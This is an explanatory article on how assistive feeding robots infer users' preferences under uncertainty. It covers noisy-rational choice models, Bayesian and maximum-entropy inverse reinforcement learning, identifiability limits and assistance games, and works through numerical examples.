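# How assistive robots learn human preferences under uncertainty

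## What an assistive robot has to learn, and how it can represent doubt

An assistive robot helps a person with a disability do everyday things such as eating, dressing or tidying up. For example, a robot arm might feed someone who cannot move their own arms. Engineers have programmed it to pick up a piece of food and find the person's mouth, but its programming doesn't specify how fast this person likes a fork to come towards their face, or when they will be ready for the next bite. The robot has to infer both from what the person does and says, and its inference can be wrong. Research on preference learning under uncertainty covers how to make that inference and what the robot should do while the answer is still in doubt.

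People need help with eating for many reasons. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, worked with six disabled adults. Four needed help with the whole meal. One was quadriplegic (paralysed in all four limbs), one had spinal muscular atrophy, one had Parkinson's disease with partial paralysis, and one had tremors of the hands and body. The other two, one with multiple sclerosis and one with osteoarthritis and an injured shoulder, needed help only with tasks such as cutting food or drinking. The woman with tremors often orders just a drink when she goes out with friends, or takes her food home.

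The World Health Organization acknowledges in *Providing access to long-term care for older people* that no worldwide count of such people exists. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) reported in April 2026 that about 8 million people aged 65 and over in Latin America and the Caribbean, 14.4 per cent of that age group, need long-term care, which covers help with bathing, dressing, eating and similar tasks. Counts of people who have difficulty eating are older. *Americans With Disabilities*, a US Census Bureau report (Taylor, 2018), estimated that 2.5 million adults had difficulty eating in 2014, of whom 947,000 needed another person's help. The survey left out nursing homes, so the true number was higher. *Prevalence and Trends of Basic Activities of Daily Living Limitations* (Heimbuch, Rhee and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 3.6 million Americans aged 50 and over had difficulty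 eating or could not eat in 2018. Robotics papers sometimes quote that figure as the number who require feeding, which is an overstatement, since more than 60 per cent of those who had difficulty eating in the Census data managed without help.

These people want different things from a robot. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of users with paralysis, concentrates on how fast the robot moves, how often it notifies the user and how far away it stops. The timing of bites is harder to specify. In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) built a feeding system with an assertiveness dial that runs from 1 to 5, and two disabled people tried it at home. A man with a spinal cord injury used setting 1, and a woman with multiple sclerosis used setting 5. The man never tried another setting, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a single factory setting probably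 would not have suited both.

A questionnaire before the first meal would not be enough to establish a person's preferences. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, points out that the preferences people report about an abstract situation may not match their preferences during the task, and that the collaboration can change what they prefer.

### Feeding as a decision problem

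The standard way to describe this situation to a computer is as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states. In the feeding case, a state includes the fork's position and speed, and whether the person is chewing or talking. In each state, the robot can take certain actions, such as advancing, stopping or pulling back. Probabilities describe how one state leads to the next. For example, if the arm advances, the fork will probably reach the mouth, but the person may turn their head. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. Finally, a reward function gives each outcome or action a number.

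A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Padmanabha and colleagues built a system with a very simple policy. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone at the throat pick up head movements, chewing and speech, and a trained model uses these signals to predict the number of seconds until the next bite. If the prediction is at or below a threshold, the arm advances; otherwise it stops. The dial sets the threshold, which is six seconds at the middle setting. This one number, which differs between users, changes the whole policy. The system was tested on recorded meals in which people without impairments had steered the arm themselves. Using the best threshold for each person raised agreement with that person's own starts and stops from 66.8 to 70.0 per cent. Even this small gain overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked each threshold after seeing which fitted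 best.

Most work on preference learning puts what the person wants into the reward function. A common choice is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is a measurable property of what happened:

reward = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

The weights θ are the preference parameters. Suppose the fork starts 40 centimetres from the mouth, and the two features are its speed, in units of 10 centimetres per second, and the person's wait in seconds. A slow approach at 10 centimetres per second takes four seconds, and a fast one at 20 takes two. A person with weights of −3 on speed and −1 on waiting scores the slow approach at −3 − 4 = −7 and the fast one at −6 − 2 = −8, so they prefer the slow one. Someone who minds speed less, with weights of −1 on both features, scores the slow approach at −5 and the fast one at −4, so they prefer the fast one. Real systems use richer features. *Control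 Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) describes a feeding robot that adjusts its approach speed and its final distance from the mouth by trading off the user's comfort, efficiency and physical strain.

*Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) treats the person's reward as the sum of a task part and a preference part. The task part is whether the food arrives, which the robot can score itself. The preference part covers spilled food, contact in the wrong place and excessive force, with weights that vary from user to user and that the robot cannot observe. More sensors would not reveal these weights. The feeding robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) had cameras, microphones, touch-sensitive skin and force sensors, but none of these measures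 how much a person minds being hurried.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state. Here the hidden part is θ. The robot holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible θ, and uses its policy to choose actions based on both this belief and what it can see. (Qin and colleagues use a two-agent version, in which the person and the robot each have their own observations.) Each of the person's actions is then evidence about θ. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

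### Reading a choice that may be a mistake

To learn preferences from behaviour, the robot must assume something about how preferences lead to actions. The simplest assumption, that people always take the best action for them, soon fails. Padmanabha and colleagues found that a single person's stop and go commands were inconsistent. The person might bring the arm forward while chewing on one occasion and wait until they had finished on another. Both are reasonable ways to eat, but a robot that assumed perfect choice would have to conclude that the person's preferences had changed between bites.

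The usual repair is the noisy-rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people take better actions more often, without always taking the best:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected later reward if the person then acts as well as possible. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, whatever the person wants. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches one, and in the limit the person always chooses it. Only the product of β and value matters, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged.

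*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the model to work by Luce in 1959, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists it among the most common models in IRL. It is popular partly because it is convenient, but there is also an argument for it. As *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts, an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has a limited budget of effort for finding out which is best does best by following this rule, where β is that budget.

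The same paper mistakenly faults the model for breaking a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The model obeys this principle, but people often do not. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a slow approach or a fast one, and a designer adds a second slow approach that differs only in coming from the left. The model now gives the two slow approaches a combined probability of two thirds, although nothing about the person has changed. A broader problem is that people's errors are not all random. The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) include people who weigh losses more heavily than gains or favour immediate rewards, which biases their choices in one direction. According to *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), the mismatch between the model and actual behaviour is a bottleneck for robots that work with people.

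The robot can use this model to update its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The two people in the earlier example give two hypotheses, "wants it slow" and "wants it fast". Suppose 70 per cent of earlier users liked the fast approach, so the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 for fast and 0.3 for slow. The new user works a pointer with head movements and can click "slower" or "faster". At the first bite, the user clicks "slower".

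Under either hypothesis the better button is worth one point more than the other. With β = 1, a person who wants it slow clicks "slower" with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73, and a person who wants it fast does so, by mistake, with probability 0.27. The new probability of "wants it slow" is

(0.3 × 0.73) / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27) = 0.54

One click has moved the robot from 30 per cent to slightly better than even. How far it moves depends heavily on the β that the designer assumed:

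| Assumed β | Chance that a person who wants it slow clicks "slower" | Probability of "wants it slow" after the click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 41% |
| 1 | 73% | 54% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% |

At β = 0 the click carries no information. At 0.5 the robot still thinks fast is more likely, and at 5 a single click makes it almost certain of slow. If the pointer slipped and the person really wants it fast, the robot in the last row is almost certain of the wrong answer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Guessing β too low is the safer error because it slows learning, whereas guessing too high makes the robot treat mistakes as evidence of what the person wants. *Reward-rational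 (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that in the limit of infinite β a choice becomes a hard constraint, and the robot discards every reward function under which some other option would have been better. One slip of the pointer then gives the true reward function a probability of zero, which no later click can raise.

### Acting on the whole belief

With many features, there are too many possible weights for a robot to track a full belief exactly. According to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, researchers either approximate the belief or compute only the single reward function that best fits the data. The second method discards the robot's doubt, which can matter a great deal when one mistake is worse than another.

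Go back to the first bite, before any click, with 0.7 on fast and 0.3 on slow, and change the stakes. If this user wants it slow, that is because a sudden approach makes them flinch with a fork near their face. If they want it fast, a slow approach is merely tedious. The robot can also ask, at a cost of two points for the interruption, and then do what the person prefers. The points here are invented for illustration:

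| Robot's action | If the user wants it slow | If the user wants it fast | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach fast | −20 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Approach slowly | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Ask, then comply | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

A robot that acts on its best guess approaches fast and scores 1 point on average. Approaching slowly scores nearly five points more, even though it suits the less likely kind of user, and asking scores higher still. If the robot can't ask, approaching fast is the right choice only when the probability of "wants it slow" is below one in six, but the best-guess rule approaches fast whenever that probability is below one in two. A robot following this rule also never has a reason to ask, because it treats its guess as certain and so expects a question to lose two points without adding any information.

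Asking is the best choice only if the person's answers are reliable enough. If they are right nine times in ten, asking is worth 6.7 points and is still the best option. At eight in ten it is worth 5.4, and the robot should approach slowly without asking. The break-even point is five in six, so the robot should not interrupt a user who answers as erratically as the β = 1 row of the earlier table implies. Users may also dislike being interrupted. Padmanabha and colleagues compared their system with one that asked diners to open their mouths whenever they were ready for a bite, and the 15 participants, none of them disabled, generally liked the prompts least, especially when they were trying to hold a conversation.

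Several kinds of evidence bear on whether robots can do all this for real people. Researchers can prove mathematically what follows from a set of assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold. This theoretical work includes the study of assistance games, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. With simulated users, researchers can check a robot's inference against a preference they specified themselves. They use measurements of real choices to test the noisy-rational model, and laboratory trials to test whole systems with people, usually people without disabilities and for about an hour. They need repeated sessions to see preferences change, and trials with disabled people, preferably at home, to learn whether the help is useful to those who need it.

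## Theory: what behaviour can reveal about preferences

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed IRL as a general problem. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. This definition assumes that the agent is optimising something, and much of the later theory concerns what happens when that is only roughly true.

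### Finding a reward function that fits

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, its action is worth at least as much as each alternative. Each comparison gives an inequality that the reward function must satisfy.

The feeding example from the previous section produces just one inequality. The slow approach has a speed of 1 unit and a wait of 4 seconds, and the fast approach has a speed of 2 and a wait of 2. If a person always takes the slow approach, their weights must satisfy

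θ_speed + 4θ_wait ≥ 2θ_speed + 2θ_wait, which simplifies to θ_speed ≤ 2θ_wait

Weights of −3 on speed and −1 on waiting pass this test, as do −30 and −10. So do −3 and +5, which describe someone who enjoys waiting. Weights of zero also pass, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to avoid any action. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

From the reward functions that fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell chose the one that most sharply separates that policy from the alternatives. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also used a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. Both criteria are sensible, but nothing in the person's behaviour supports them. The method returns one reward function without showing how many others would have fitted equally well.

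In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm gets close to the demonstrator's performance even if it never recovers the true reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected reward under given weights depends only on its average feature totals. Suppose a person steers the arm and takes the slow approach for eight bites in ten. Their approaches average 1.2 units of speed and 3.6 seconds of waiting, which scores −7.2 under weights of −3 and −1. A robot with the same averages would match the person's score under these or any other weights. However, the robot only does as well as the demonstration, so if the person made the two fast approaches by mistake, the robot will reproduce the resulting loss of reward.

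Many policies can have the same average features, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a principled way to choose between them. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the observed averages, they take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself least beyond what the averages require. When actions have predictable results, this distribution is

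P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where f is the path's feature totals and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all paths. This is the noisy-rational model applied to whole paths instead of single actions, with β absorbed into the weights. The learner then looks for the θ that maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log P over the observed paths. Divided by the number of paths, its gradient has a simple form:

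gradient = average features observed − average features the model expects

In the example, the observed averages are 1.2 for speed and 3.6 for waiting. With both weights at zero, the model gives each approach a probability of one half, so the expected averages are 1.5 and 3. The gradient is therefore −0.3 for speed and +0.6 for waiting. The learner moves the weights in that direction until the model also predicts eight slow approaches in ten, and it stops at about −0.28 for speed and +0.55 for waiting. These weights would imply that the person likes to wait. Weights of −3.39 and −1 predict the same behaviour but would imply that the person dislikes waiting. The learner arrived at the first pair only because its search started at zero. The model assigns probabilities to what the person will do next, but the learner produces a single estimate of θ, with no measure of its uncertainty.

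That may be good enough for predicting behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. On 7,403 trips that the model had not seen, its most likely route matched the driver's for 79 per cent of the distance on average, compared with 72 per cent for a rule that always picked the fastest route and 77 per cent for a noisy-rational model of each separate turn. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a later version for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But neither result shows that the weights are right. The taxi study also fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, whereas a feeding robot must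 learn how one diner differs from the next.

Modelling whole paths also avoids an oddity in modelling single actions. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. A model of noisy choices at each junction gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, and it gives different probabilities for the return journey. The path model gives each route one third. It still has the duplicate-option problem from the previous section, because if two of the three routes are nearly identical, they get two thirds between them.

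Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to settle on one reward function, so the learner should keep a probability distribution over all of them. Their Bayesian IRL multiplies a prior by the noisy-rational probability of each observed action:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(θ) × product over observed actions of P(action | θ)

This is the belief update from the previous section, extended to every reward function the robot considers possible. In the example, the posterior includes both possibilities, that the person likes waiting and that they hate speed, and the prior determines how much weight each receives. A designer who thinks few people enjoy waiting for food can give the first a low prior probability. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when the demonstrator is perfect and the learner knows their whole policy, Ng and Russell's method picks the most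 probable reward function under a particular prior.

Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from this posterior instead of calculating it exactly. Their algorithm starts at a random reward function, proposes a small change, and checks whether the optimal policy is still the same. If it isn't, the algorithm updates the policy. It then accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the new reward function is compared with the old one. After many steps, the reward functions it has visited approximate the posterior. The repeated planning takes a lot of computation, which *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces by sampling the values of actions and working back to rewards, a much easier calculation. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that practitioners tend to prefer maximum-entropy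 IRL because it copes better with large problems.

A robot that will learn nothing more needs only the average reward function under its posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for this average is the robot's best policy. This is why the robot in the previous section did better to approach slowly, even though the user probably wanted it to approach fast. A robot that can ask a question needs more than the average, because the value of asking depends on how much the best action differs between the possible reward functions.

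### One behaviour, many reward functions

More data narrows a posterior, but some differences between reward functions never show up in behaviour. The standard example is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for each move to

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between zero and one that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Suppose the slow approach has two halves, ignore discounting, and give the halfway point a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of zero:

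| Movement | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast approach | −8 | −8 |
| Slow approach, first half | −3 | +7 |
| Slow approach, second half | −4 | −14 |
| Slow approach, total | −7 | −7 |

The person gains potential on reaching the halfway point and loses it on leaving, so the totals do not change. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a state, so a noisy-rational person would also behave the same way under both reward functions, and make the same mistakes, even though the second column describes someone who loves having a fork held in front of them and hates the final few centimetres.

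This matters when circumstances change. Suppose the robot has recorded these rewards for its actions, and the person moves to a wheelchair whose tray blocks the first half of the slow approach, so the fork stays where it started. Under the original rewards, the robot loses three points on each blocked attempt and should switch to the fast approach, but under the shaped rewards it gains seven points each time and should keep pushing against the tray forever.

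Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out the extent of this ambiguity in 2021, for a noisy-rational person who allows for their own later noise. Even if the robot knows the person's policy exactly, it can assign any value to each state, and for each such choice of values exactly one reward function fits the policy. A task with 100 states therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined, however long the robot watches. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching the person in as few as two environments can determine the reward function, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

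The same remedy distinguishes the two sets of weights that maximum-entropy IRL could not tell apart. If the person chooses between an approach that starts now and one that starts two seconds later at the same speed, only the weight on waiting affects the choice. Someone with a weight of −1 chooses the immediate start 88 per cent of the time, and someone with a weight of +0.55 does so 25 per cent of the time.

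Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in which it watches demonstrations. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of θ. Then it repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would be most informative about the parts of θ that are still uncertain. In simulated mazes, a version that skipped the first stage learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a learner that rotated through the mazes in a fixed order did from 100. This version often chose mazes where every goal was out of reach. The simulated demonstrator then wandered at random, which revealed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. A care recipient might lose patience if asked to attempt impossible tasks, and the method counts demonstrations without considering how tiring they are. The method also can't learn about preferences that none of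 the available environments bring out.

The results above assume a constant discount factor, so a person who prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one keeps that preference as both draw near. Real people often switch. Suppose someone divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives, a form of hyperbolic discounting. Offered 10 points in four steps or 15 points in six, they value the options at 2.0 and 2.1 and plan to wait. Four steps later the options are worth 10 and 5, and they take the 10. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate) shows that when people discount this way, IRL generally can't recover enough about the reward function to identify the best policy. This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged in the environment where the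 robot watched.

Another response to ambiguity is to keep every reward function that is consistent with the evidence, without assigning probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this with several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, the learner has an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. If a caregiver always uses the fast approach and their limit is one point, the robot can discard every reward function under which the slow approach is better for the diner by more than one point. The learner keeps only the reward functions that remain after applying this test to every demonstrator, so each new demonstrator can shrink the set but not enlarge it.

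Kim and colleagues proved that a group of mediocre demonstrators can be enough to identify the reward functions that make the best policy optimal, provided that their shortcomings rule out enough wrong ones. On the same data, maximum-entropy IRL can stay wrong by a fixed amount because it tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often. But the guarantee depends on the limits being correct. If the caregiver's habit really loses the diner three points, the robot may discard the correct reward function. A reward that is the same everywhere also satisfies every limit, so the zero-reward problem remains, and Kim and colleagues need extra rules to choose a useful reward function from the set. Without probabilities, the robot can plan for the worst case but can't calculate an expected reward to decide whether a question is worth asking.

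### Preferences or mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what an observer could learn about people's preferences without assuming anything about how they turn those preferences into actions. It splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule for turning a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that policy.

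A person who always chooses the slow approach may want it slow and choose well, may want it fast and always choose the worst option available, or may choose slow out of habit, whatever they want. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching for longer or by changing the environment. But the first implies that the robot should approach slowly, and the second that it should approach fast.

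When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this does not help here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding just two minus signs turns a program for someone who wants it slow and chooses well into one for someone who wants it fast and chooses badly. The habit account is also about as short as any account can be, since it contains little beyond the behaviour itself. An accurate description of a real person, with their lapses of attention and their temptations, is probably much longer. A robot that favoured the simplest account would therefore tend to reject the accurate one.

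Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer has to make assumptions that behaviour cannot supply. Modest assumptions may be enough. For example, assuming that people choose a better action more often than a worse one rules out a person who always chooses the worst action and a person whose habits ignore their preferences. The noisy-rational model includes this assumption when β is above zero. I think most people would accept it as a description of food choices, but it can fail for users of assistive robots. If someone's tremor pushes the joystick to the left, they may go left more often even when going right would be better.

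Researchers would rather learn such quirks from data than guess them. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations across similar tasks, and found it difficult without prior knowledge of the person.

Some apparent mistakes may also be good decisions based on something the robot can't see. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. The paper calculates the smallest amount of missing information that would make every decision look right. The calculation can't show whether that information existed, so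 the analyst still has to decide whether to trust the records or the doctors. A robot with no thermometer presents the same problem if a diner hurries it only when the soup is going cold.

Economists have long built this idea into their models. Dynamic discrete choice models, which Rawat and Rust compare with IRL, assume that people always choose what is best for them. Each option's value includes a random term that the person can see but the economist can't. If these terms follow a particular bell-like curve, called an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form as in the noisy-rational model.

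The two fields therefore fit much the same equation to the same data, but they imply different behaviour for a robot. In the previous section, a person who wanted a slow approach still clicked "faster" 27 per cent of the time. The equation cannot show whether those clicks were slips or reflected something the robot can't see, such as sudden hunger. A robot that is sure of the person's preference should ignore them in the first case and obey them in the second.

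Economists mostly estimate reward functions to predict the effects of policies that no one has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners which predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. IRL researchers mostly want to train machines. Both groups need preferences that carry over to new conditions, so both face the identifiability problem.

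Such predictions are harder still when the agent's beliefs are unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems and assumes that the observer can see how well each decision turned out. In its example, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments and must then choose between them for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. The AI's past behaviour doesn't reveal which treatment it will choose, because that behaviour is consistent with more than one belief about how blood pressure affects the disease.

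### The cost of a slightly wrong model

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred preferences. Hong and colleagues proved two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. In both, the learner picks the single θ that makes the demonstrations most likely under its assumed model. The model's error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives the person's true choice probabilities and grows as the model's probabilities get further from them. Both theorems also assume that the right model would identify θ, which excludes the ambiguities described above.

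The discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as choosing a speed. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every θ, but whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong. If θ runs from 0 to 1, the estimate is off by more than 0.7. The demonstrated actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so the error is not due to unlucky data.

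Hong and colleagues illustrate this with an action between 0 and 1 and a reward that is highest when the action equals θ. For example, θ could be a diner's favourite setting on a dial that controls the robot's speed, from 0 (slowest) to 1 (fastest). Suppose that diners who like the slowest setting are also hugely attracted to a tiny sliver of the dial around 1. The sliver is so narrow that this quirk barely changes their overall choice probabilities. But if the robot observes only a choice of 1, it infers that the diner likes the fastest setting, when they actually like the slowest. Real people are unlikely to behave like this, because the quirk would have to affect exactly the actions that the robot happened to see, but not almost identical ones.

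The encouraging theorem excludes such quirks by requiring both the person's true policy and the assumed model to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. It can have only one peak, so each action points to one region of θ. Hong and colleagues put it in terms of ice cream: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

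expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the average is over the states that the person actually visits. The bound is linear in the model's error, but it limits the squared error in θ. To halve the guaranteed error in θ itself, researchers would have to cut the model's error to a quarter.

The condition can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the person move up has two separate ranges of θ to choose from, and a small error in the model could change which one they pick. The condition also fails in the example with two approaches to the mouth. Some changes to the weights leave the choice probabilities exactly as they were, so c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

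Hong and colleagues also bound the model's error for two specific biases, a false belief about what actions do and an excessive focus on the near future. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multipliers are very large. With the discount factor of 0.98 and the five actions used in their grid tests, the multiplier for false beliefs is at least 75,000. The theory therefore supports the claim that better models help, but its bounds are too loose for an engineer to use.

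Their experiments suggest that errors are much smaller in practice. In the gridworld tests, a simulated person crossed an eight-by-four grid towards a goal whose reward the learner had to infer. The person could stop early at a waypoint worth one point and had to avoid lava, and 30 per cent of their moves went astray. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others were short-sighted. Across three layouts, small differences between the person and the learner's model of them led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from a simulated pilot's flying. Some pilots misjudged the effect of the engines, and others were still learning to fly.

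Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. They trained one program to imitate all ten players and used it as the true human policy. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell steadily.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had one number to infer, and each improved model was a blend that already contained the right answer. A researcher who corrects one bias and overlooks another might get no closer to the truth. The players were also alone at the controls, whereas a person using an assistive robot responds to a machine that moves too.

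## Theory: assistance games between a person and a robot

An assistive robot usually moves while the person is still showing what they want, and the person can see it moving and act differently as a result. An assistance game models how each responds to the other, given that they share a reward function that only the person knows.

### From a hidden goal to a shared game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents an early version of the idea. In its hidden-goal MDP, a person picks a goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and then takes turns with an assistant. The assistant sees everything except the goal and tries to maximise the person's reward. Because the person follows a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, they are part of the environment, and the assistant faces a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden.

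Fern and colleagues proved that even this restricted problem is PSPACE-complete, so probably no method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also found an easier version, in which the assistant offers to help with one action before each of the person's actions. The person accepts if they consider that action a good one, and a wrong offer has no penalty. The assistant then does well by offering the action that suits the most probable group of goals, counting only goals that fit the person's behaviour so far. Each rejected offer at least halves the total probability of the goals that remain, so with eight equally likely goals the assistant makes at most three wrong offers. The assumption that wrong offers have no penalty is reasonable for shortcuts on a screen, but less so for a robot moving a fork towards someone's face.

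They tested related methods with 12 graduate students, who fetched objects in a simulated grid of rooms while an assistant tried to open the right doors for them. Two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions the students needed by 51 and 55 per cent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the person from a part of the environment into a player. Their game, now usually called an assistance game, consists of:

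- a set of states;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters, and a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a starting distribution over states and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

At the start, the person learns θ and the robot does not. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

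In an assistance game, the robot's objective never changes, although its beliefs about how to achieve it do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning, infers their reward function and adopts it as its own. That robot would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game would try to get it for the person.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach, since they benefit when the robot understands them, and the robot a reason to learn. The designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for either. Fern and colleagues' model can't represent the person's incentive to teach, because it fixes the person's policy before the assistant acts.

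### Planning for two players

Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve, because each must reason about what the other knows. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game can be turned into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players can see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the person a rule, such as "click 'slower' if you want it slow, and do nothing if you want it fast". The person applies the rule to their own preferences, and the coordinator uses the resulting action to update its belief about θ.

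Each hidden state of this POMDP combines an ordinary state with a value of θ, so a game with 100 states and five possible preferences has 500 hidden states. The proof also shows that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the rest of the game's history.

The difficulty is the number of rules. If the person has |A_H| actions and there are |Θ| possible preferences, the coordinator can choose from |A_H|^|Θ| rules and can combine each with any of the robot's actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients, each player has three actions: prepare one ingredient, prepare the other, or do nothing. The coordinator then has 3² × 3 = 27 options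 at each step if there are two possible recipes, and 2,187 if there are six.

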